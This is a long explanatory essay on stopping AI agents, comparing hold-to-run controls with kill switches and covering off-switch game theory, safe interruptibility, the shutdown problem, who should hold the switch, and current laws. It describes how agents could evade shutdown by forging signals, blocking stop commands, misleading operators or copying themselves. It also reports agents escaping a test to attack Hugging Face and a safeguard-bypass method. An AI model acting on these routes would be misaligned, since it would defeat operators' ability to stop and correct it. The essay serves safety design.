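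Designers of industrial plants work out the order of shutdown steps in advance and provide several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms first. If a measurement such as pressure crosses a set threshold, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to a defined safe state. If that fails, relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. In a common design, losing power or a signal also moves the plant toward its safe state. This resembles a hold-to-run control, except that losing the signal starts a planned shutdown instead of freezing everything.

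A shutdown plan doesn't help if nothing triggers it. In 2014, a release of toxic gas killed four workers at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas. Control room staff had received alarms about high pressure but attributed them to a familiar problem with condensed liquid in the pipes. A hold-to-run control probably would not have saved the workers either, because the staff were present but misjudged the cause of the alarms.

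The software that carries out the shutdown also needs protection. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because the malware had accidentally shut the plant down. An agent's shutdown procedure would be similarly vulnerable if the agent, or somebody who had hijacked it, could rewrite the procedure.

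A machine may also need something to keep it safe after it stops. On July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own, so it also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept pressurized. That locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down. The air pressure slowly leaked away, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

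The Lac-Mégantic train stood still for hours before it rolled away, so checking that it had stopped would not have revealed the danger. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure unattended trains. A company that freezes an agent similarly needs to check whether anything will get worse while the agent waits. For example, a temporary copy may expire or a payment may become overdue.

Perez points out that a halted agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to deal with each of them. The order of the steps also matters. If a company first cancels the only credential that can delete the scheduled tasks, those tasks may run while somebody looks for another way to delete them.

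### A database that is half moved

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 100,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent copies them in batches of 1,000 and deletes the originals of batches it has already copied. When its operator's presence signal ends, it has copied 50,000 records and is partway through deleting the originals of the thirtieth batch. It has deleted 29,600 originals so far. The records are now in three groups:

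- 50,000 are only in the old database
- 29,600 are only in the new database
- 20,400 are in both

The simplest response is to freeze at once, which prevents the agent from deleting anything else. But the company's website will be missing 29,600 customers if it uses the old database and 50,000 if it uses the new one. The situation may also get worse, because a customer could change an address in one copy of a record but not the other.

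The agent could instead finish its current step by deleting the last 400 originals in the batch. That would bring the number deleted to exactly 30,000, making it easier to see where to resume. But it wouldn't bring back any missing customers, and if the operator let go because the copies were faulty, it would destroy 400 more good records. Finishing a step makes more sense when an interruption would damage something, such as a record the agent is halfway through writing.

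Rolling back means undoing the changes. A program could repair the website by copying the 29,600 missing records back into the old database, but this would require 29,600 more changes after the operator has gone and would carry over any errors in the copies. Restoring a backup made before the move would avoid those errors but lose any changes customers had made since.

Databases can also group changes into a transaction, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. This works well for a few related changes, but a transaction covering the whole move could lock records for hours, and ordinary transactions don't cover two separate databases. A transaction also can't recall an email the agent has sent to customers. Perez notes that many agents now in use have no way to roll back their actions.

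The last option is to hand the job over to a person, who can find out why the signal ended and check the copies before choosing what to do. That person needs a reliable list of what the agent has copied and deleted, preferably one that the agent can't edit. Handing over can take a while, especially at night, and the database has to be left in some state until then, so a handover usually starts with a freeze.

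For this database, the best response is probably to freeze and alert a person, who would check a sample of the copies and then run an ordinary, tested program to restore the missing originals. If the website can't wait, the company could let that program start automatically, as long as it leaves the new copies alone so a person can still check them.

Better still, the agent could copy all 100,000 records, check them, and switch the website to the new database before deleting anything. If the signal ended halfway through the copying, the old database would still be complete and the website would keep working. Somebody could resume the job or discard the copies the next day. The agent would need a person's approval before the final deletion, but by then the decision would no longer be urgent.

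### Freeze by default or prepare an ending?

The case for stopping everything by default is that nobody may be supervising what the agent does next. A freeze is easy to understand and test, doesn't require the agent to judge its own situation correctly, and works even when the designer hasn't anticipated the problem. The Cruise accident shows how a second maneuver meant to improve safety can do more harm than staying still.

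Drones and chemical plants support the case for preparing an ending for each task, because stopping them immediately is often more dangerous. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) also warns that an AI shutdown could disrupt daily operations and that organizations need a plan. Operators will also be tempted to bypass the control if they face a mess whenever they let go. But prepared endings take work to design and test, and each action they include could go wrong.

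The choice depends mainly on what a half-finished task leaves behind.

| Task | What a sudden freeze leaves | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents and drafting a report | An unfinished draft | Freeze |
| Testing code in a sandbox | A broken copy that nobody else uses | Freeze |
| Sending invoices to 5,000 customers | Some customers billed and others not | Freeze, with a list of the invoices sent |
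| Moving records after deleting originals | Customers missing from each database | Freeze, then restore the originals |
| Making two trades that offset each other | One trade made, with a risk of losses if prices change | Complete or reverse the pair within set limits |
| Controlling a building's heating in winter | Heating stuck on or off | Return control to an ordinary thermostat |

Freezing is a good default because much of what agents do resembles the tasks in the first two rows. For a task like those in the last two, a company should write and test the ending before the agent starts. If nobody can find a safe ending, an agent that stops whenever its signal drops is unsuitable, at least until somebody divides the work into smaller steps.

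Any permission to finish also needs a limit. In the database example, permission to "finish the task" would let the agent copy another 50,000 records and delete another 70,400 originals unsupervised, so the control would have almost no effect.

Aviation regulators set a much narrower limit in 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Perez explains that the US order grounding the aircraft took effect immediately but let planes already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing", with no new flights after that. The planes could not stop in midair, and letting airlines finish the day's schedule would have defeated the order's purpose.

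A company could limit what an agent does as it shuts down in the same way. Before work begins, a person would approve a short list of closing actions and store it at a gate outside the agent. When the signal ended, the gate would allow only those actions, up to a fixed number and for a fixed time, and then block everything. If a program can restore 100 records a second, putting the 29,600 missing customers back would take about five minutes. A ten-minute limit would allow for some delay without letting the program run all night. If time ran out before the job was done, the gate would freeze it and alert a person, with a list of what remained.

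The control still doesn't distinguish between reasons for a release. An operator who loses connection when their train enters a tunnel would want the agent to follow the prepared ending, but one who has just seen it deleting the wrong customers' records would want it to freeze at once. The operator therefore needs a kill switch that skips the ending, much as a robot technician can get a stricter stop by squeezing the enabling switch instead of releasing it. An operator who is absent or cut off can't press the kill switch, so the agent will follow the prepared ending even when a freeze would have been better.

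## Agents that have a reason to keep the switch held

An Uzi has no goals, so nothing inside it works to keep a hand on the grip, but an AI agent has a task that it can often do better if its operator's signal never ends. If training has taught the agent to choose whatever actions score best, some of those actions may keep the signal going. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell says of a robot sent for coffee, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so an agent doesn't need to fear being stopped to have a reason to prevent it.

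Perez thinks this is what is really new about agents compared with escalators and trains, because a capable enough agent could work around an attempt to stop it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that recent models mostly comply with shutdown requests, but none complied in every scenario.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a game between a person and a robot that isn't sure whether a planned action would be good for that person. Let U be the action's value to the person. The robot has three choices:

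- It can act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

Only the person knows U, the value of the action. Suppose the agent believes the action has an 80 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting without deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the agent defers, a competent person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average.

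In general, deferring to a competent person is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over everything the agent thinks possible. Deciding alone is worth max(E[U], 0), which can't be larger, because the agent has to make one choice for all cases while the person can pick the better outcome in each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

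The agent has an incentive to defer because it is unsure how much its action is worth. If it were certain the action was worth +10, it would expect 10 from acting and 10 from deferring to a person who never stopped it by mistake. Even a small chance of a mistaken stop would make acting the better choice.

The result also depends on the agent's goal. If it scored 10 for finishing the job regardless of harm, it would get 10 by acting and an average of only 8 by deferring. The result also requires that the person know U and decide accordingly, and that stopping be worth 0, which isn't true when a database is half moved. Finally, the game consists of a single decision, and the person's answer is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

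### Operators who make mistakes

Some people shouldn't be able to switch an agent off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler is a poor judge of how well the car is doing it.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of deferring to an operator who makes any mixture of mistakes. Of the actions the operator allows, it is the expected gain from the good ones minus the expected loss from the bad ones. If the operator chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring in the example is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. This falls to 4, the value of acting alone, when e is one third, so an agent whose operator is wrong more often than that would do better to act alone.

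The agent can gain by getting around the operator only if the operator sometimes stops good actions. If the operator allows everything, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting alone. An inattentive operator is dangerous because bad actions get through, but gives this kind of agent no reason to tamper with the switch.

Making an agent doubt itself more, to strengthen its incentive to defer, can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this happens when the agent has more doubt than the evidence justifies, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

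### When the signal fails by accident

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't model a switch that someone has to hold, so the calculations below extend their game. Suppose the agent can act only while the operator's signal continues, and the signal fails by accident with probability q. A failure stops even a good action, and the result is worth 0. Deferring is then worth 8(1 − q), while getting around the control is still worth 4. The two are equal when q is 0.5, and above that the agent does better by getting around the control.

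Similarly, in the original game, the robot has evidence that its action was bad if a person switches it off, but not if lightning does. To the agent, a false release is like lightning, and so is a release by an operator who has fainted or gone to lunch, even though the control is supposed to stop the agent in those cases. People usually press a kill switch because they think something is wrong, so a hold-to-run control produces many more stops that give the agent no evidence about its task than a kill switch does.

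A formula in the paper separates the two effects. If the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the operator allows the action, and π′ measures how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the operator overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is the benefit of an operator who responds to the action's quality, and the second is what the agent would lose if the operator overruled it at random. Accidental releases shrink the first term and enlarge the second.

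A long job can easily reach a failure rate of 50 percent. With 14 network outages a day, each long enough to end the signal, a job that takes more than about 70 minutes will probably meet at least one. The limit is lower when the operator is inattentive. Suppose the operator never stops a good action but catches only 14 percent of bad ones, about the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Deferring is then worth about 4.6 before any accidents, and a failure rate of 12 percent is enough to remove the incentive to defer. If the operator is perfect but each accident causes a loss of 12, the limit is 20 percent.

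An agent has a much stronger reason to defer if accidental stops do little harm. If an accident only pauses the agent, and the delay reduces the payoff by 1, deferring is worth 8 − q. Even if an accident were certain (q = 1), deferring would be worth 7, well above the 4 from acting alone. A company therefore has a reason beyond convenience to make its agents easy to resume.

These figures assume that the agent can get around the control easily and reliably. If an attempt is difficult or likely to fail, it is worth less than 4, and the agent will tolerate more accidents.

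### Would an uncertain agent really defer?

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent might not defer to its operator. The agent might not value learning, in which case it has no use for the operator's answer. Even an agent that does value learning might not be certain that it will learn what people actually prefer. For example, operators might keep holding a switch only to avoid losing an afternoon's work, and the agent could mistake this for approval.

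The operator may also know less than the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that in that case an agent may avoid shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder and has checked that a complete backup exists, but the operator can't see the backup. A sensible operator would let go of the switch. The agent expects this and knows the deletion is harmless, so it can serve the operator better by deleting the folder first. An agent that was wrong about the backup would reason the same way.

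### Learning from interruptions

Training can also give an agent a reason to avoid being stopped. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and an interruption changes the rewards it collects.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Working outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would prefer the outside work. A robot that could disable its shutdown button might learn to do that instead.

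Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't keep it from eventually learning to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. A robot with this property would keep going outside and would have no learned reason to prevent shutdowns or seek them.

Whether an agent has the property depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a common method, estimates an action's value from the immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. A forced shutdown in the rain doesn't change this estimate, because carrying the box is still the best next action. Another method, Sarsa, uses the next action that actually happens, which on rainy days is the shutdown. With no discount for delay, Q-learning would value the trip outside at 1 and Sarsa would value it at 0.5.

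Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa isn't. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, the agent updates its estimate with the action it would have chosen itself. They also prove that designers could make an idealized agent safely interruptible. This agent learns to act well in a very wide range of environments, but no real computer could run it.

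The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps exploring, so early in training the agent must sometimes ignore the button. Its chance of obeying rises toward certainty only over time. A company would want to do the early training in a simulator.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the property extends to methods that search directly for behavior with a high total reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested one such method in a small grid world where a supervisor could halt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. The method learned to disable the switch, as did ordinary Sarsa. Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa mostly left the switch alone.

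But an agent that disregards everything that overrides its choices will also disregard damage to itself. In a second grid world, the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The methods that left the off switch alone took the whisky, while those that disabled the switch avoided it.

Developers generally train language models with methods that raise the total score directly, so the reassuring results for Q-learning may not apply to today's agents. Safe interruption is also harder when several agents learn together, because interrupting one can change what the whole group learns, according to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

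Safe interruptibility is also a poor fit for stops that an agent should expect. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that is switched off at two every morning, and suggest that it should prepare for the stop as well as accept it. An agent whose operator goes home at six is in the same situation. If it acts as though the signal will never end, it has no reason to avoid starting a delicate job at 5:55.

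### The shutdown problem

An agent that understands its situation could plan around a switch it has never encountered, so training isn't the only source of trouble. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting it is hard to meet all three conditions at once.

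Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Thornley lists six conditions that most useful agents would seem to meet, such as thinking at least one step ahead and preferring better odds of a better outcome. An agent that meets them will try to prevent the press if it prefers what would happen if it kept running, and will try to cause it if it prefers what would happen after a shutdown. With a hold-to-run control, the agent would try to get the operator to keep holding on in the first case and to let go in the second.

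An agent that didn't care how long it ran would avoid both problems, but Thornley shows that this is difficult to combine with being useful. For example, an agent might discover facts and prefer finding more of them, whether its run is short or long. If it can find between zero and five facts in either kind of run, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If it can also consistently rank every pair of outcomes, it can be indifferent in at most six of these cases. In the other cases, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to influence the button.

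This problem is worse with patient agents. A useful fact-finding agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to find 101 in the next step. Thornley shows that the same agent would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. An agent on a hold-to-run control might likewise spend some of its time making sure the signal continues.

A company could train its agents to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts this would be enough, because an agent might learn to avoid only the tricks its trainers had thought of. It could still mislead the person, make promises or threats, build a decoy button, or create a copy of itself that doesn't respond to the button. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

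### A request to stop is also information

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that Thornley's theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would like to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to obey. Thorstad concludes that the theorems alone don't show that it would be hard to stop an agent on the verge of a catastrophe.

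Thorstad's argument works better for a kill switch than for a hold-to-run control. Pressing a kill switch is a request to stop, but a hold signal may end only because the operator's phone has died. An agent could reasonably conclude that a release with no explanation probably has a harmless cause, and so see little reason to stop. A separate button for real trouble would let operators send the clear request that Thorstad relies on, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to stop after an ordinary release.

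Another approach removes the preference for longer runs. Building on Thornley's work, Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds and to choose each available length of run equally often. An agent like this has no reason to prolong the signal. Thorstad objects that the agent gives up a lot of useful work. If a short run earned one coin and a long run earned 101, it would average 51, while an ordinary agent would choose the long run and collect 101.

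This objection is weaker for an agent on a hold-to-run control, because the operator is supposed to decide how long it runs. The loss matters more if the indifference spreads to ordinary decisions. For example, a delivery robot that is indifferent to its battery running out might not recharge when it needs to.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a related requirement, that an agent's preferences about its task and its preferences about shutdown shouldn't depend on each other. The warehouse robot's choice between sorting and carrying boxes would then be independent of its preferences about its switch.

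### How an agent could defeat each switch

The two kinds of switch give an agent different incentives. The table assumes a remote kill switch that sends a stop command to the agent's computer.

| What the agent does | Remote kill switch | Hold-to-run control |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the operator's messages | The stop command never arrives, and the agent keeps running | The signal ends, and the agent stops |
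| Forges the operator's messages | No benefit, since the agent runs without any message | The agent keeps running after the operator has gone |
| Convinces the operator that all is well | The operator doesn't press | The operator keeps holding |
| Finds a route around the block | The agent keeps running | The agent keeps running |

Hold-to-run controls have an advantage over kill switches because breaking a connection is usually easier than faking one. An agent with access to its own network settings could cut itself off from a kill switch with a single command, perhaps by accident. To get past a hold-to-run control, it would have to forge the presence signal, which is much harder if the signal needs a key that the agent can't use.

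That makes the operator the weaker point. An agent may send its operator messages all day, and it could exaggerate its progress or what would be lost by stopping. It could also have some task half finished at all times, so that letting go is never convenient.

An agent can learn to keep operators holding the switch without planning to, because a company that rewards completed jobs also rewards any habit that happened to keep operators holding on. Throwing out the interrupted jobs isn't a safe remedy. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if operators let go mainly when an agent is doing damage, the discarded jobs would be the ones that could have taught it not to.

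An agent can also talk people out of pressing a kill switch, but a bored operator forgets about the switch, and the agent keeps running without having to persuade anyone. With a hold-to-run control, a bored operator may let go, so the agent has to keep giving the operator reasons to keep holding it. Operators could protect themselves by checking the agent's claims against a record it can't edit, such as the log at the gate that its actions pass through.

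## Who should hold the switch and what the law requires

An Uzi's grip safety releases for anyone whose palm presses it, including the children in Massachusetts and Arizona, and it is usually clear who is holding the gun. An AI agent may work for one person through their employer's account, using a second company's model on a third company's computers. The person or any of the three companies might maintain the presence signal, and a government might want to as well.

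### Who can see the danger and who can stop it

In this table, "deploying company" means the company that puts the agent to work, and "developer" means the company that made the agent's model.

| Candidate | What they can usually see | What they can block |
|---|---|---|
| User | What the task was for and whether the result looks right | Their own agent |
| Deploying company | Its own records, and complaints from staff and customers | Its tools, its accounts and all its agents |
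| Developer | The model's output for many customers, where contracts allow | Further output from models on its own servers |
| Cloud provider | Traffic and computing load, but little about their purpose | The servers it rents out |
| Public authority | Mostly what companies report | Little directly, but it may be able to order others to act |

The user is the closest equivalent to the shooter. They may be the only one who knows that an email was meant for a different Anna, but they probably can't see what the agent's helpers are doing.

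The deploying company has a wider view. Perez notes that banks, hospitals and airlines often come across AI problems before the developer does, though they can't inspect the model. Deploying companies can also buy fairly precise switches. According to Axios, one from Salesforce lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or the company's entire account.

A developer can look for suspicious patterns across many customers, but it will miss some. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in every test and caught only eight in all ten. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download also can't stop the copies running on other people's computers.

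In the Hugging Face break-in, the company that could see the harm didn't control the agents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it out without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. A hold-to-run control at OpenAI would have stopped the agents only if someone there had let go, but the people with the best reason to let go worked at Hugging Face.

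Perez imagines a similar problem at home. An agent lets an internet-connected oven overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. He would require such equipment to have a manual stop that anyone present can use. The oven would need this kill switch even if a parent elsewhere were holding a presence signal.

### Who has stopped AI systems so far

Perez's study of AI incidents found no stop in about 80 percent of cases, and it also shows who stopped the system in the rest. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. He had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently read the reports on 1,400 incidents and record what had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

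The system was stopped in 241 of the remaining 1,213 cases. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies stopped them in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A technical cutoff within the system, the closest thing to a kill switch in the ordinary sense, stopped it in only 32.

The 80 percent without a stop includes harms that were over almost at once, so the figure doesn't mean that somebody could have reached a switch in time in every case. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck's trailer. In another case, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and continued its patrol. Withdrawing a system afterward didn't count as a stop.

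Among the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez classed 340 as cases where one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal authority to stop the system and 126 lacked the technology.

Agentic systems showed the opposite pattern, with the missing element technical in 30 cases and legal in five. This seems to support building better controls into agents, but only six of the 30 systems were software agents, too few for us to learn much about agents that work with files and accounts. Fifteen were vehicles and eight were robots.

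The database is also less likely to include harms that someone quietly prevented, and half its incidents date from before about 2024, when agents were much less common. In about 80 percent of cases the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on feasibility in only about 60 percent. Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had set in advance and his own judgment. When he checked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five.

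The finding that legal authority was usually missing depends partly on one of those rules, which treats deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Reversing the rule's decisions in the 78 disputed cases it settled would lower the legal share from 80 percent to 77 or 68 percent, depending on how Perez reclassified them. The finding that most systems weren't stopped is more robust. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83 percent had no stop.

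### When they disagree

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the government pointed to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It still complied, and because it couldn't sort users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method.

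The government had the authority to order the stop but relied on the company to carry it out. The company had no precise way to do that, so the result was much broader than the order. A better switch wouldn't have settled the two sides' disagreement about the evidence.

Smaller disagreements will be more common. A user may let go of the switch because an agent's invoices look wrong, while the finance department wants them sent by five o'clock. If anyone who objects can stop the agent, the most cautious person decides, which is sensible when a pause does little harm. But if the company can override the user, the user doesn't really control the agent.

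After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state adopted a compromise that required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. A company could apply the same rule to its AI agents. A junior employee who noticed a problem would then not need to find someone willing to listen, though the operator could still refuse to stop the agent.

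### One holder or several?

If one person holds the switch, everyone knows who is supposed to be supervising the agent. But that person can fall asleep, believe a misleading progress report, or keep a harmful agent running because their bonus depends on it.

It is also unfair to hold the person at the switch accountable if they have no real control. Perez explains that legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for a person whose main function in an automated system is to absorb the blame. An employee who keeps sending the signal that lets 50 agents act, with no time to check any of them, could easily become one.

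Adding holders can help or hurt, depending on how the control combines their signals. As an invented example, suppose that holders fail independently, that each holder's signal has a 2 percent chance of dropping by accident in any hour, and that each holder has a 30 percent chance of holding on when an agent does something dangerous.

| Rule | Chance of a false stop in an hour | Chance that a dangerous agent keeps running |
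|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 30% |
| Three holders, and any one can keep the agent running | 0.0008% | 66% |
| Three holders, and at least two must hold | 0.1% | 22% |
| Three holders, and all must hold | 6% | 3% |

Letting any one of the three holders keep the agent running is the least safe choice. The Tangara's pedal and handle worked this way. Requiring all three to hold is much safer but would cause a false stop about every 17 hours. When several people are in an industrial robot's danger zone, all of them must hold a switch for it to run, because each of them could be hurt and a stopped arm does little harm.

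Requiring two of the three looks better than a single holder on both counts, but the advantage would be smaller in practice. All three signals might travel over the same network, and each person might watch less closely because two others are supposed to be watching. The company would also have to pay three people to do what one did before.

Requiring every party to hold the switch also gives each of them a veto. A cloud provider in a billing dispute could halt a hospital's agents by letting go, and a government could halt the agents of a company it disliked.

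For most agents, it is probably better to have one named operator hold the presence signal and to give kill switches to the deploying company, the developer and the cloud provider, who may see a danger the operator misses. The agent would then depend on only one person's connection, but any of the three could still stop it. They could also abuse a kill switch, so they should have to record each use and the reason for it. Perez also proposes that government emergency orders expire after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary, and that each order state the conditions for restarting.

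Deciding who may restart an agent needs as much thought as deciding who may stop it. If the operator can immediately restart an agent that the developer has just stopped, the operator can override the developer's decision. If everyone has to agree to a restart, the agent can stay off for a week because one person is on holiday.

### Checking who is holding

Perez describes a real agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. It had inferred who its owner was mainly from the display name and the tone of the conversation, without further checks.

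The most obvious way for an impostor to abuse a kill switch is to stop an agent that should keep running. A hold-to-run control creates a worse risk, which is that an impostor could keep the agent running after its real operator has let go. The control therefore has to verify every signal that extends the agent's permission, for example with a key on the operator's own device.

A hold-to-run control can't verify a release in the same way, because a cut cable looks just like an operator letting go. An attacker who can't imitate the operator may still be able to stop the agent by blocking the signal. This is usually a smaller problem than an attacker keeping the agent running, but it could be serious for an agent that controls a hospital's supplies.

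The most sensitive command is the one that changes who holds the switch. In Perez's case, the stranger ended up with the owner's privileges, so the real owner could have lost the ability to stop the agent. Perez recommends keeping both authentication and the stop independent of the agent, which prevents the agent from deciding whether someone sounds like its owner.

Someone can hold a genuine key without having the right to use it. A contractor's key, for example, might still work a week after the contract ends. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The part that checks the signal therefore needs an up-to-date list of who is on duty for each agent. When shifts change, the new operator should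 start holding the switch before the old one lets go, or every handover will cause a false stop.

### What the law requires

Very few laws deal with stopping AI systems, and most of those that do are written for kill switches. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven had binding requirements for some kind of stop. The seven are the EU's AI Act, a California law on labeling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese one. Under all seven, the system or service keeps running until somebody decides to act.

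Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws cover stopping an AI system while it is running. The others mainly restrict a service or its use. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets state agencies require a suspension.

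Perez says his list is probably incomplete. He also left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving. Those laws are more likely to include hold-to-run requirements.

#### The European Union

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", which describes a kill switch. The article doesn't require a hold-to-run control, but one might qualify as a similar procedure because letting go interrupts the system. The system must also halt in a safe state, so a control that stopped the system partway through moving a database might not comply.

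The provider must build in a stop button, and the deploying company chooses who can press it. No public authority can press it. The deploying company must also suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may be dangerous. But the provider writes the instructions, and the deploying company may have no independent way to discover the risk.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or lending, so they wouldn't cover many ordinary agents. Under the Act's original timetable, they would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

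The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires hold-to-run controls in some situations. For example, when someone has to operate a machine with a guard removed, its dangerous functions may run only while the person keeps operating the control. The regulation takes over this rule from an older directive, which it replaces in January 2027. The regulation is meant to protect people near machinery, so it doesn't help with an agent that only edits a company's files.

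#### The United States

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a switch that works on demand. It covers companies that offer others access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

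The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

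Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would provide that authority, but not quickly, because companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident and the Secretary could act only after one had happened. Its definition of an incident also excludes anything that occurs during structured testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so OpenAI might argue that the attack didn't count, although the agents had escaped from the test environment by then.

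Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. In August, Lieu called for Congress to pass it that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

Feldgoise and colleagues list three other American measures among recent proposals for AI kill switches. Two are bills in Congress, Senate bill 5417 and one that Representative Tom Kean introduced in the House, and neither has become law. The third is an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on September 18 to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. The order didn't need a vote to take effect, but advancing the creation of a switch is not the same as requiring companies to have one. None of the three seems to call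 for a hold-to-run control.

The most developed proposal for a government-held control is the chip license that officials must keep renewing. Perez observes that its value depends on who decides whether to renew it and on what evidence. It would also need different legal safeguards. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an official has to issue an order, which the company can challenge in court. With a license, officials could stop a company's computers by failing to renew it, perhaps only because the office was short of staff, and the company might have no order to challenge. To address this, a law could set a deadline for each renewal and require written reasons for a refusal. It would still have to specify what happens if the office misses the deadline, since renewing the license automatically would create a false hold.
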